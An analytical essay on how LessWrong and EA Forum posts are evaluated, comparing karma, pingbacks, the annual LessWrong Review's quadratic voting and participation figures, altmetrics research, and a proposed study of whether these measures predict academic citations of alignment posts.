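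Defenders reply that the users with the most karma disagree with each other about a lot, and that well-argued dissent still gets upvotes. One defender suggested checking whether the top posts match the opinions of the top users, but both sides argue mainly from experience and have produced little data.

Karma isn't specific to a subject, which may be the more serious problem for measuring the influence of alignment research. Someone who earned 10,000 karma by writing about nutrition has a 9-point strong vote on a post about the mathematics of agency. The Alignment Forum score is better for giving expert opinion more weight, because the forum invites members based on their alignment work, but few people can vote there.

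### Links from later posts

LessWrong first offered pingbacks, listed at the bottom of a post's page, as an experimental feature and described them as equivalent to "cited by".

Pingbacks avoid many of the problems with academic citations to posts. A link contains the post's unique code, so the software doesn't have to match misspelled titles or link a username like tamsin_q to the name Tamsin Quill. Like a citation, a pingback takes more effort than a vote, and a high-karma user's link counts the same as anyone else's.

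In December 2023 the LessWrong team published a table of posts by pingback count. It was a one-off analysis, and the site has no running total that readers can sort by. The table gave four measures for each post:

- its karma
- the number of pingbacks
- the total karma of the posts linking to it
- the average karma of those posts

Three well-known posts from 2022 show how far karma and pingbacks can differ. "AGI Ruin" is Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. "Simulators", by the pseudonymous writer janus, argues that language models are best understood as simulating the characters and situations in their text. "A central AI alignment problem", by Nate Soares of MIRI, argues that an AI system's abilities may suddenly extend to new situations while its good behaviour does not. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

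| Post | Karma | Pingbacks | Pingbacks per 100 karma |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AGI Ruin" | 870 | 158 | 18 |
| "Simulators" | 612 | 127 | 21 |
| "A central AI alignment problem" | 273 | 96 | 35 |

Karma and pingbacks put these three posts in the same order, but the gaps are very different. "AGI Ruin" has more than three times the karma of Soares's post but only about 1.6 times the pingbacks. The order reverses when the posts are ranked by pingbacks per point of karma, and Soares's post has almost twice as many as "AGI Ruin" on that measure, possibly because it popularized the term "sharp left turn" and later writers link to it when they use the term. Someone choosing posts by karma alone could easily pass over it in favour of a post with 400 karma that hardly anyone built on.

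Ranking posts by the total or average karma of the posts that link to them can change the order again. Suppose "Lazy Oracles" has 20 pingbacks from posts that average 10 karma, and another post has 5 pingbacks from posts that average 100. "Lazy Oracles" has four times as many links, but its total is 200 and the other post's is 500. These measures are meant to distinguish a link in a widely admired post from a link in one that hardly anyone read. They are also subject to all the distortions of karma, through the linking posts. The average is especially easy to skew, since a post whose only link is from a 400-karma post would rank above both.

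Pingbacks have some of the same faults as citation counts. Authors link to their own earlier work, particularly in a series, where each instalment may link to all the others. Critics link to the posts they criticize. Older posts have had more time to collect links. It is unconfirmed whether the 2023 table excluded authors' links to their own posts.

The biggest difference between pingbacks and academic citations is that pingbacks come only from posts on the same site, so the people who link to a post largely belong to the same community as the people who voted for it. A post could have 158 pingbacks without anyone outside LessWrong having used it, and a post that shaped several papers and a company's safety policy could have only three. Pingbacks are good evidence that an idea became part of the forum's discussions, so they are useful for tracing the history of alignment ideas, but they can't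 replace a search of papers.

### Eight posts and their estimated impact

None of this shows whether posts with more karma do more good. One attempt to find out used estimates from *Relative Impact of the First 10 EA Forum Prize Winners* (Sempere, 2021), which scored posts on an invented scale of "quality-adjusted research papers". On this scale, a particularly valuable paper scores 1, a fairly valuable paper about 0.1 (the example given is the Goodhart paper by Manheim and Garrabrant), and an excellent blog post about 0.01.

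Sempere scored only eight of the ten winners on this scale. *What is the relationship between impact and EA Forum karma?* compared the midpoint of Sempere's range for each of the eight with the post's karma. The published version gives a correlation of about 0.4 with a p-value of about 0.3, while a draft had 0.5 and 0.2. A p-value of 0.3 means that if karma and impact were unrelated, samples of eight posts would still show a correlation at least this strong about 30% of the time. By the usual formula, a correlation of 0.4 in eight cases is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.9, so the relationship could be strong, absent or moderately negative.

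More posts would narrow that range, but the impact scores are a bigger problem. They are Sempere's guesses, and Sempere warned readers not to take them too seriously and admitted to pulling some of the numbers "out of thin air". The range for a review of AI alignment research and charities is 0.04 to 0.8, a factor of 20, and its midpoint, 0.42, depends almost entirely on the upper guess. For some winners, Sempere also scored the project and the write-up separately. The write-up of a donor lottery scored between 0.05 and 0.25, while the grants it described scored between 0.5 and 4. With only eight posts, the choice between those scores could change the correlation substantially.

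The sample contains only prize winners, so it can't show whether karma separates good posts from poor ones. Karma also influenced at least one of the impact scores, because Sempere treated the many upvotes on a post about a hiring round as a sign that people had found it valuable. A fairer test would choose posts at random and use judges who hadn't seen the karma. The LessWrong Review does neither, but it collects the judgments of many people instead of one.

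## The annual LessWrong Review

The LessWrong team compares its annual vote on older posts to peer review. Posts must be at least a year old, which the team hopes is long enough for hype to fade and flaws to surface. The results reflect more hindsight and more deliberate voting than karma does, but far fewer people vote.

### From nomination to the final vote

Each Review covers the posts of one calendar year and starts around the end of the following year. The invented post "Lazy Oracles" is from 2021, so it would belong to the Review that started in December 2022.

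*Are we full of bullshit?*, the December 2025 announcement of the Review of 2024 posts, describes three phases:

1. Nomination takes two weeks. Users cast preliminary votes, and a post needs at least two positive ones to go further.
2. Discussion takes about a month. Users write reviews, which are special comments that evaluate a post. The organizers want specifics, such as how a post changed the reviewer's plans or what misunderstanding it caused. Without at least one review, a post drops out.
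3. The final vote takes two weeks. Voters have to at least skim a post's reviews before settling their vote on it.

Users can also nominate writing published elsewhere, such as an essay on a personal blog, by submitting a link. During the Review of 2022 posts, LessWrong published its table of pingback counts, which could help people find posts worth nominating.

One user pointed out that requiring a review has a drawback, because a critic who writes the first review of a weak post puts it into the final vote. The user suggested letting reviewers flag a review as critical so that it wouldn't count towards the requirement. Someone replied that any review also brings a post back to the front page, where its admirers may see it and vote for it, but wasn't sure that this needed fixing.

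### What a vote costs

Each voter has 500 points to spend. A vote of strength 1 costs 1 point, a vote of 4 costs 10, and a vote of 9 costs 45. These prices fit the formula

cost = n(n + 1) / 2

where n is the strength of the vote. The first unit of strength costs 1 point, the second costs another 2, and the ninth costs another 9. This is a form of quadratic voting, so called because the cost grows roughly with the square of the strength. For the price of a single vote of 9, a voter could give 45 posts a vote of 1.

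Suppose a voter fills in this ballot:

| Strength of vote | Cost of each | Number of posts | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 45 | 4 | 180 |
| 4 | 10 | 12 | 120 |
| 1 | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| −4 | 10 | 2 | 20 |

The ballot covers 48 posts and uses 350 of the voter's 500 points. If "Lazy Oracles" has one of the 4s, the voter could raise it to a 9 with another 35 points, raise three other 4s the same way, and still have 10 points left. One user objected that 500 points is too many, because very active readers can use them all while everyone else must either exaggerate their votes or waste some points. If a voter exceeds the limit, the software shrinks all of their votes in proportion.

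The software then multiplies each vote by the number of points the voter's strong vote is worth on an ordinary post. A vote of 4 for "Lazy Oracles" would add 24 to its total if the voter had 1,000 karma, and 40 if they had 25,000.

Only the gaps between posts' scores affect the ranking, so a voter can use fewer points by voting against the posts they like less. To favour 40 posts out of 50 equally, a voter could give each of the 40 a 4, which uses 400 points. Giving the other ten a −4 instead creates the same gaps and uses only 100. After the first Review, one voter admitted subtracting 2 from every vote, partly for this reason. The tactic was probably rare, since positive votes outnumbered negative ones by nearly five to one. An organizer said they would prefer a positive vote to simply mean that the voter liked the post.

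### Changes since the first Review

In the first Review, which covered posts from 2018, users nominated posts by writing comments, and only users with at least 1,000 karma could vote. Each voter had 500 points and could put any number of them on one post. One voter used 465 points to cast a vote of −30 against "Realism about Rationality". Another used 10,000 points, and the organizers discarded that ballot.

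In the Review's second year, LessWrong opened the vote to users with less karma. It later replaced nomination comments with preliminary votes because the number of posts kept growing, from 1,500 in the first Review to 4,250 for 2021.

For several years, the Review counted votes from users with at least 1,000 karma three times as much as other votes. A user with 1,000 karma therefore had the same weight as one with 50,000, and three times the weight of one with 999. *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* calls this an "arbitrary cliff" and explains the switch to weighting votes by each user's strong-vote strength. Most long-standing users now have a multiplier of 8 or 9, and a few have 14.

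The published charts show votes before the software multiplies them, so that voters are harder to identify. Adding up the charted votes therefore gives different totals from those that decided the ranking.

### How many people take part

Pace reports in *2018 Review* that 59 of the 430 eligible users (about 14%) voted and that 39 people wrote 120 reviews. *2019 Review* reports 88 voters the following year, 61 of whom had at least 1,000 karma. The table shows the available figures by the year the posts appeared.

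| Year of posts | Posts written | Nominated | In the final vote | Voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1,500 | – | 75 | 59 |
| 2019 | – | – | 116 | 88 |
| 2021 | 4,250 | 291 | – | – |
| 2022 | 5,330 | 339 | 168 | – |
| 2023 | 6,264 | 662 | 209 | 408 |
| 2024 | 4,826 | 671 | 196 | 363 |

The nomination figures for 2021 and 2022 come from *The LessWrong 2022 Review*, and those for 2024 from *Voting Results for the 2024 Review*, which LessWrong published in February 2026. Nominations seem to have doubled between the 2022 and 2023 posts, but the organizers may have counted differently, perhaps including posts with one positive vote in one year and requiring two in another. The last two figures for the final vote also leave out posts with negative totals.

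Most voters judge very few posts. Of the 363 people who voted on the 2024 posts, only 135 cast six or more votes.

It is unconfirmed whether a Review of 2025 posts had started by 5 December 2026. The seven earlier Reviews all started between 21 November and 5 December.

### Books, prizes and top placings

LessWrong published printed sets of essays based on the results of the first three Reviews: *A Map that Reflects the Territory*, *The Engines of Cognition* and *The Carving of Reality*. The editors worked down the ranking until they ran out of room and skipped posts that didn't suit a book, such as a very long annual review of AI charities, so inclusion in a book is a poor measure of how a post did in the vote.

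Since then, the main reward has been a place on a web page for the top 50 posts of each year. *Announcing 'The LeastWrong' and review winner post pages* (kave, 2024) introduced the page under the joke name "The LeastWrong", with the posts sorted into six "books", two of which are about AI. The site now calls it Best of LessWrong. The page also shows reviews with at least 10 karma, so critics get space there too. LessWrong has also given cash prizes to authors and reviewers. For the Review of 2022 posts, it awarded prizes of $50 to $200 to 31 of 227 reviews.

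In the Review for 2019, high-karma voters ranked Christiano's "What failure looks like" first and the introductory post of the "Risks from Learned Optimization" series, by Hubinger and colleagues, second. Both are among the best-known alignment posts. The rest of the top 15 included book reviews and essays about clear thinking, since the Review covers everything on LessWrong.

The 2023 results also mixed alignment with other subjects. "AI Control", which is about keeping AI systems safe even if they try to subvert the safety measures, came first. A piece of life advice came second, and a post about raising adult intelligence through gene editing came third. Joe Carlsmith won the Review of 2024 posts and had six posts in the top 50.

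### How closely the votes follow karma

After the first Review, a member of the LessWrong team offered at least $100 for the best analyses of the results. One reader used the published spreadsheet to calculate the correlation between posts' karma and their vote totals. Pearson's r was 0.355, so karma accounted for about 13% of the variance in the votes. With only 75 posts, the 95% confidence interval for r is roughly 0.14 to 0.54.

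Excluding one post, "Affordance Widths", raises r to 0.425 and the share to 18%. The post finished on −140, and an organizer doubted that it would have done so badly if voters hadn't known who wrote it. Many of them apparently didn't want its unpopular author in a "best of" book. The organizer feared that votes in general had measured prestige as well as truth and usefulness, and wanted to ask about these separately. The current ballot still has a single vote, on how important a post was.

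Karma predicted Review votes better among posts with less than about 150 karma than among those with more. One user saw this as weak evidence that popular posts attract upvotes because they are already popular, as in the Reddit experiment by Glenski and Weninger. A change in the voting rules may also explain the difference. Until June 2018, every vote on LessWrong automatically counted at the voter's full strength, which could have inflated the karma of popular posts from the first half of that year.

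The organizers reported "little correlation" for the 2019 posts as well, but *2019 Review* gives no number. It describes the 2018 result in the same words, so "little" may well mean something like 0.355. habryka, who wrote that part, called the 2019 result an important sanity check, because a Review that reproduced the karma ranking would add little information. habryka trusted the Review's results much more than a list of posts sorted by karma.

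### Whether noise could produce the same result

habryka is right that a perfect correlation would make the vote redundant. But a low one doesn't show that the vote is informative. If every voter had rolled dice, the correlation with karma would be close to zero and the Review would pass the check easily.

The first Review certainly had room for noise. A typical post apparently got only 10 to 20 votes, so a single −30 could change its position a great deal. How much this matters depends on the reliability of the results, meaning how closely they would correlate with a second vote by a fresh group of similar people. Random error in either measure lowers the correlation between them:

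observed r = true r × √(reliability of karma × reliability of the Review)

If karma and the Review both have a reliability of 0.9, the observed correlation of 0.355 implies a true correlation of about 0.39, and the Review mostly measures something that karma doesn't. If karma's reliability is 0.9 but the Review's is only 0.14, the true correlation is 1. In that case, Review voters are judging exactly what karma measures, but so noisily that the two rankings look different.

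A reliability as low as 0.14 seems unlikely. In the second and third Reviews, high-karma voters and all voters chose almost the same top ten. This is weak evidence, though, because the first group is part of the second, and made up 61 of the 88 voters for the 2019 posts. A better test would randomly split the votes on each post in half and correlate the halves. The results pages show individual votes, so anyone could do this, but it is unconfirmed whether anyone has.

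The way posts reach the final vote may also lower the correlation. Only 4% of the 2024 posts had a review and a positive total. If posts with very low karma rarely get that far, the calculation leaves out most of the low-karma posts that voters would also consider unimportant. Karma could therefore be useful for separating the best 200 posts from the other 4,600, even if it ranks those 200 poorly.

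In the discussion of the 2024 Review, someone proposed an "anti-review" of posts that many people upvoted but that turned out to be false or confused. Someone replied that you could find such posts by comparing karma with the Review results. But some of the differences would be noise, and a faddish post that nobody nominated wouldn't have a Review result.

The written reviews could be valuable even if the votes are noisy, as long as people learn from them. Several reviews of 2018 posts substantially changed Pace's mind. *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* reports that at least one review influenced its author's votes, but that not many did.

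### The EA Forum's Decade Review

The EA Forum copied the process for its Decade Review, which covered the first ten years of writing on effective altruism and opened in December 2021. Users nominated 592 posts. According to *Decade Review Update*, the forum followed LessWrong in requiring reviews because it wanted people to reconsider old posts rather than rely on the karma those posts had received.

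*Karma Police*, an EA Forum post, compares the Decade Review's results with inflation-adjusted karma and finds a rank correlation of 0.47. Karma predicted LessWrong's first Review almost equally well, with a correlation of 0.46, when the comparison uses each post's place in the vote. The lower figure of 0.355 for LessWrong comes from using vote totals instead.

The figure of 0.47 also depends on how the author ranked posts missing from the karma list. The author collected the top 150 posts in the Decade Review and the top 371 by adjusted karma. More than half of the 150 weren't among the 371, and the author gave each of them a karma rank of 1,000. A post that was 372nd by karma would therefore be ranked 628 places too low.

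Suppose, for example, that the top four posts in a review rank 10th, 371st, 200th and 372nd by karma. The correlation between review and karma ranks is 0.69, but it rises to 0.84 if the last post is counted as 1,000th because it just missed the list. With different posts, this substitution could lower the correlation. Since it affected more than half of the Decade Review posts, 0.47 is only a rough estimate. The comparison also leaves out posts with high karma that finished below 150th in the Decade Review, the ones karma may have overrated.

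*Karma Police* treats a correlation of 0.47 as good enough for karma because it uses the Decade Review as the standard of quality. habryka took a similar result as reassurance that the Review was worth the effort. Both conclusions assume that the Review results are good, which the correlation can't establish.

### Whose judgment the vote reflects

High-karma voters and everyone else usually agree about the top posts, but not always about the winner. For 2020, voters as a whole gave first place by a wide margin to microCOVID.org, a tool for estimating the risk of catching COVID-19 from everyday activities. Voters with at least 1,000 karma and members of the Alignment Forum preferred Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines. An organizer considered giving both posts extra prize money.

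The votes of Alignment Forum members are more relevant to a post's influence on alignment research than the votes of all participants. In the first Review, members ranked a technical post, "Are minimal circuits daemon-free?", in their top ten, higher than voters as a whole did. Separate results are unavailable for most years, so a researcher usually has to use a ranking that includes votes from people who read LessWrong for other topics.

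AI posts may now have an advantage because many readers come to LessWrong for AI. One user argued that a run of AI posts at the top would partly reflect this, and would discourage people from writing about anything else. The user suggested separate lists of 25 AI posts and 25 other posts. Under the present rules, someone who visits only for AI can help AI posts by voting against all the others.

People also tend to vote on posts they have read, and more people read posts with high karma. An organizer acknowledged that this alone would produce some correlation between karma and votes. In the first Review, about 71% of votes were neutral, which could mean that the voter found the post unremarkable or had never opened it.

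"Thoughts on Human Models", co-written by Scott Garrabrant, may have suffered from this. The post is about the risks of building AI systems that model people. One of Garrabrant's colleagues considered it among the five or so most important LessWrong posts on AI safety in five years, and was sad to see it finish so low in the Review of 2019 posts. The colleague hadn't reviewed it, partly because they felt that praise without detailed arguments would carry little weight. A long technical debate about the post began only after the vote had closed.

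Forecasts could make the vote less independent. LessWrong has been experimenting with prediction markets in which people bet on how posts will do in the Review. The market on whether "Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024" would make the top fifty opened at 14% and later stood at 24%. If voters see these odds, they may read and support the posts that look likely to win. If traders also base their bets on karma, some of karma's influence would return through the market.

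The organizers introduced the markets to keep the Review in people's minds all year. *Deeper Reviews for the top 15 of the 2024 Review* explains that they don't continuously update the nomination results because they want to discourage tactical voting. But the same post lists the top 50 so far to help people spot posts they think are overrated or underrated, so anyone could see the leaders before the final vote.

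*Karma Police* proposes going much further and sorting the EA Forum's posts by market forecasts of how well they will do in a future review. Readers might find good posts sooner. But the forecasts would influence which posts people read, and those readers would later vote in the review that settled the bets.

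## Whether karma and Review results track academic citation

Nobody appears to have published a study comparing the karma, pingbacks or Review results of forum posts with their later academic citations. Kirchner and colleagues had thousands of posts and papers in one dataset, but they compared the texts and didn't look at votes.

The closest attempt on a related forum is *What is the relationship between impact and EA Forum karma?*, which compared karma with one person's guesses about the impact of eight posts and did not use citations. The correlation was similar for karma (0.433), its logarithm (0.445) and its square (0.416). The fitted line made implausible predictions. On the impact scale, a good blog post is worth ten thoughtful comments, but the line predicted 67.3 karma for the post and 67.0 for a comment. It predicted 475 karma for a particularly valuable paper, but Vasco Grilo, who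 did the analysis, thought the right figure was closer to 10,000.

### Nine alignment posts

The table lists nine well-known alignment posts from the years that the first five Reviews covered. A blank cell means the figure is unconfirmed. The last column counts the papers known to cite the post or its paper version, so each number is a minimum rather than a total from a citation index.

| Post | Karma | Review rank | Paper version | Known citing papers |
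|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Embedded Agents" (2018) | | 1 | Yes, of the whole series | |
| "The Rocket Alignment Problem" (2018) | | 2 | None known | |
| "What failure looks like" (2019) | | 1 | None known | 2: Kirchner and colleagues (2022), *AI Alignment* (February 2024 version) |
| "Risks from Learned Optimization: Introduction" (2019) | | 2 | Yes, of the whole series | 2: the same two papers |
| "Gradient hacking" (2019) | | 42 | None known | 1: *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) |
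| "Draft report on AI timelines" (2020) | | 1 | Not on arXiv by August 2022 | |
| "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" (2021) | | 4 | None known on arXiv | |
| "AGI Ruin" (2022) | 870 | | None known | |
| "The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective" (2022) | 97 | | Yes | 1: Großmann (2026) |

The 2018 ranks come from Pace, and the 2021 rank comes from *Voting Results for the 2021 Review*. The ranks for 2019 and 2020 reflect only voters with at least 1,000 karma. The karma figure for "AGI Ruin" dates from December 2023.

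Some posts without a paper version do very well in the Review, and papers cite some of them. Voters ranked "What failure looks like" next to the introduction to "Risks from Learned Optimization", and the same two papers cite both works, although only the second has an arXiv version. "Gradient hacking" finished 40 places lower, but a paper still cites it as the origin of a term.

The last two rows are very weak evidence that karma doesn't track academic citation. "AGI Ruin" has nine times the karma of the post below it, which Richard Ngo and two co-authors turned into *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022). Großmann cites that paper and not "AGI Ruin", but this is only one citation in one paper. A full search could easily find dozens of papers that cite "AGI Ruin".

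The table can't support a correlation, because it has only two karma figures and the citing papers are ones whose reference lists somebody had already examined. The posts are also all famous, so they can't show what happens to a typical post with 40 karma.

Garrabrant's "Goodhart Taxonomy", whose paper version has the best-documented citation history, isn't eligible for the table because the post came out two days too early for the first Review.

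### Early attention and citations for ordinary papers

There is much more evidence about ordinary papers. Since about 2010, researchers have collected "altmetrics", counts of how often people mention or save a paper online, and compared them with citation counts.

In *Do 'altmetrics' correlate with citations?*, Costas, Zahedi and Wouters (2014) studied 500,229 papers from the second half of 2011 and counted their citations through 2012. Altmetric.com supplied mention counts from several social networks, blogs and news sites. In *Alternative metrics in scientometrics*, Bornmann (2014) pooled the correlations from earlier studies. Bornmann's analysis also covers Mendeley and CiteULike, which researchers use to save papers and organize their references.

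| Early signal | Costas and colleagues, Spearman | Bornmann, pooled r |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets or other microblogs | 0.167 | 0.003 |
| Blog mentions | 0.126 | 0.12 |
| Facebook | 0.099 | – |
| News sites | 0.076 | – |
| Google+ | 0.060 | – |
| Saved in CiteULike | – | 0.23 |
| Saved in Mendeley | – | 0.51 |

Blog mentions account for about 1.4% of the variation in citations and Mendeley saves for about 26%, according to Bornmann's figures. Other studies report broadly similar results. *Scholarly use of social media and altmetrics* (2016), a literature review, gives a correlation with citations of between 0.1 and 0.2 for blogs, but 0.3 for news. Zahedi, Costas and Wouters (2014), in *How well developed are altmetrics?*, found a Spearman correlation of 0.49 between Mendeley readers and citations in a random sample of 20,000 papers.

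Averages can make the link between mentions and citations look much stronger than it is. In the data from Costas and colleagues, papers with no mentions averaged 1.28 citations, papers with one mention averaged 2.36, and papers with five or more averaged 7.85. Yet selecting papers by mentions would miss most of the highly cited ones. About 5,000 papers in the sample were in the most cited 1%, and the 2,000 or so papers with the most mentions included only about 500 of them. More than half of the top 1% had no mentions.

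Blog mentions were better than tweets at picking out highly cited papers, even though they correlated less with citations overall. A blogger who writes about a paper has usually thought about it longer than someone who shares a link. If forums work the same way, a pingback may be a better sign of future citations than an upvote, at least for the best posts.

How closely online attention tracks citations depends heavily on the field. *Tweets vs. Mendeley readers* (2014) gives correlations with citations for papers published in 2011. For Mendeley readers, the correlation was 0.677 in general biomedical research but 0.351 in public health. For tweets, it was 0.181 and 0.074 in the same fields. Mathematics and computer science, the category closest to alignment research, had the least online attention of the five broad fields that Costas and colleagues examined. Only 5.4% of its papers had any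 mentions, and neither mentions nor the journal's citation record helped much in identifying the top papers.

Small studies have produced far higher figures. *Altmetrics* (2013) lists one that found a correlation of 0.69 between tweets and Google Scholar citations, using 55 highly cited articles from a single journal about medicine and the internet. The *Altmetrics* paper's own sample of 60 communication articles gave 0.09. Chance alone probably can't explain the gap, since the 95% confidence intervals, roughly 0.52 to 0.81 and −0.17 to 0.34, don't overlap. The choice of articles seems to have mattered more, and a study of 50 famous LessWrong posts could be misleading for the same reason.

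### Applying these results to forum posts

These studies all cover papers whose citations an index can count. Costas and colleagues could use only papers with a DOI, which excluded 30% of the 2011 publications in their database. The same rule would exclude nearly every forum post. The coefficients therefore describe how attention relates to citations when the citation counts are fairly good, a condition that forum posts don't meet.

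Karma also differs somewhat from the signals in the table, because most people who upvote a LessWrong post will never write an academic paper. A researcher who saves a paper in Mendeley may well be planning to cite it, so a high correlation between saves and citations is unsurprising. One testable implication is that Alignment Forum karma should predict citations better than LessWrong karma, because a larger share of Alignment Forum voters write papers.

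Most of the papers (85%) had no mentions, which could have weakened the correlations for papers. But when Costas and colleagues repeated the analysis on the roughly 74,000 papers with at least one mention, the results improved only marginally. Almost every post has some karma, so for posts the zeros that could weaken a correlation are in the citation counts.

Attention may also cause citations. Among more than 8,000 machine learning papers, those that social media influencers shared had median citation counts two to three times those of papers matched on nine characteristics. High karma keeps a LessWrong post on the front page, where people who write papers may see it. Karma could therefore predict citations even if the voters were poor judges of research.

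### How a simple correlation could mislead

Suppose someone looks up a list of posts by title in a citation index and correlates the citation counts with karma. The five invented posts below show what could happen. Of these five, the posts with more karma always have more actual citations.

| Post | Karma | Papers citing the work in any form | Citations the index shows for the post |
|---|---|---|---|
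| A | 300 | 40 | 1 |
| B | 200 | 20 | 0 |
| C | 150 | 12 | 12 |
| D | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| E | 60 | 2 | 2 |

Post A has an arXiv version, and 39 of its 40 citing papers cite only that version. The index has no record of post B. Spearman's coefficient between karma and the actual number of citing papers is 1, but it falls to −0.5 when the index's counts are used.

Arrebola found that researchers cited some LSE blog posts even when a journal article on the same work was available. A study therefore can't correct for posts that were turned into papers by assuming that every citation went to the paper.

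The age of posts also distorts the result. A post from 2018 has had four more years to collect citations than one from 2022, but it probably has less karma because of karma inflation. Combining posts from both years could produce a negative correlation even if karma predicted citations well within each year.

Author fame raises the correlation between karma and citations. Forum readers are more likely to open and upvote a post by Paul Christiano, and researchers are more likely to know about it when they write a paper. His post's karma and citation count could both be high for that reason alone, and a newcomer who wrote the same post might get neither the votes nor the citations.

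A post's topic also affects its karma. Kniejski (2025), in *I modeled how much LW karma crossposts get based on EA karma*, looked at 189 posts that appeared on both LessWrong and the EA Forum between March and September 2025. EA Forum karma and topic together accounted for 59% of the variation in LessWrong karma, and posts about AI safety did better on LessWrong than posts about other causes. AI papers are also more likely to cite posts about AI. A comparison of karma and citations across all topics could therefore show a correlation even if voters can't tell good alignment research from bad.

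The Review can produce the opposite problem. In the results for 2021, the three posts ranked above "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" are about the strength of everyday evidence, the difference between public relations and reputation, and how to name a price you would be happy to be paid. AI researchers have little reason to cite any of them, so a study that included these posts would count them as failures with academics despite their success with voters.

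### A better test

A good study could start with every Alignment Forum post from 2018 to 2022 that has at least 30 karma. The oldest of these posts are now almost nine years old, and the newest will be four by the end of 2026. Counting only the citations from each post's first four years would give them all the same amount of time to be cited.

The 30-karma threshold keeps the work manageable but, like the Review's final vote, it leaves out low-karma posts, which could make the measured correlation too low. Adding a random sample of posts below the threshold would show how much it affects the correlation.

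A test of whether karma predicts citations should use the karma a post had soon after publication, for instance from a web archive's copy of the page from a month later. Papers that cite a post send it new readers, some of whom vote, so today's karma may partly result from the citations it is supposed to predict.

The citations should come from the reference lists of alignment papers, without self-citations. Each post needs separate totals for the forum version and the paper version, and a joint total. The researchers could then fit a model such as

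log(expected citations) = a + b × log(karma) + year + topic + author

where the last three terms allow for differences between years, subjects and authors. The number that matters is b. If b is 0.5, a post with twice the karma of an otherwise similar post should have about 41% more citations, because 2 to the power of 0.5 is 1.41. If b is 0, karma adds nothing to what the year, topic and author already predict. A negative binomial model would suit these data, because it can handle counts that include many zeros and a few very large values.

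The author term could be an author's earlier citations or, better, a separate adjustment for each person who wrote several posts. The second option compares citations to Christiano's high-karma posts with citations to his low-karma posts, so his fame can't produce the result.

Review results could be added to the same model, but only for a minority of posts. Of the 4,250 posts written in 2021, 149 received at least one review. Vote totals would work better than ranks. According to *prizes for the 2021 review*, two posts stood out that year, six or seven more formed a cluster, and the rest trailed off smoothly, so the posts in tenth and thirtieth place may be much closer in votes than their ranks suggest.

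A study would need about 540 posts to have an 80% chance of detecting a simple correlation of 0.12, Bornmann's figure for blogs, but only about 30 to detect one of 0.5. Kirchner and colleagues collected more than 2,000 Alignment Forum posts, so there are probably enough, although controlling for author would require more than these minimums.

Different results would support different views:

- If karma still predicts citations of either version after all the adjustments, voters are recognizing something that academics also use.
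- If the relationship disappears once the model compares posts by the same author, karma mostly reflects who wrote the post.
- If Alignment Forum karma predicts citations but LessWrong karma doesn't, the expertise of the voters matters.
- If karma predicts which posts get a paper version but not how often papers cite them, votes may influence authors more than they influence academia.
- If Review votes predict citations among posts with equal karma, the extra year of hindsight is worth having.

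Karma would also need to predict a post's later citations better than its early citations do. Church, Chandrasekar and colleagues (2025), in *Is Peer-Reviewing Worth the Effort?*, found that a paper's early citations predict its later ones better than its venue does. If a post's first-year citations predict its citations over the next three years much better than karma does, there would be little reason to use karma as a forecast after that first year.

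### Two readings of a weak correlation

A weak correlation after all these corrections could mean that forum voters judge research poorly. Brad West, replying to Grilo, expected karma to be only weakly linked to impact because people upvote what they can easily follow. West thought a post with modest karma from a few careful readers might do more good than one with karma in the hundreds. A commenter on *Review AI Alignment posts* doubted that a Review of alignment work would engage well with the details, because typical commenters didn't seem to know enough machine learning to judge them.

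Some of the Review's supporters share part of this worry. One organizer had hoped it would show whether LessWrong was accomplishing important things, but concluded that it mostly identified posts people had liked reading. Someone who skimmed the top 50 posts from 2022 thought about five had taught them something substantial and another ten had given them a short, useful idea with a name. Papers may cite those ten quite often, because a named idea is easy to cite.

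The other possibility is that citations are a poor measure of what forum users value. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of AI safety research, covers only peer-reviewed work. It calls LessWrong and the Alignment Forum central platforms for some communities and acknowledges that a comprehensive analysis would include them. If other researchers also limit themselves to peer-reviewed work, even an excellent post will get few citations from them.

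Many posts also aren't meant to contribute to the academic literature. "Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty", a long discussion, reached the top ten for 2021, although the organizer who awarded the prizes found it hard to read and thought it lacked easily digestible takeaways. It could have changed the way many researchers think about the problem without giving them a result to cite. In an older LessWrong discussion about academic publishing, one participant argued that the community should reward a paper only if it led to something good, such as useful new research, and not just to more citations.

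The citation data alone aren't enough to choose between these explanations. A panel of alignment researchers could help by rating a random sample of posts with the author names and karma hidden. If their ratings matched karma but not citations, citations would be the weaker measure, and vice versa. The panel would have to include people who rarely use the forums, because regular users might repeat the forum's opinion. This test would work best for obscure posts, since most alignment researchers would quickly recognize "What failure looks like".
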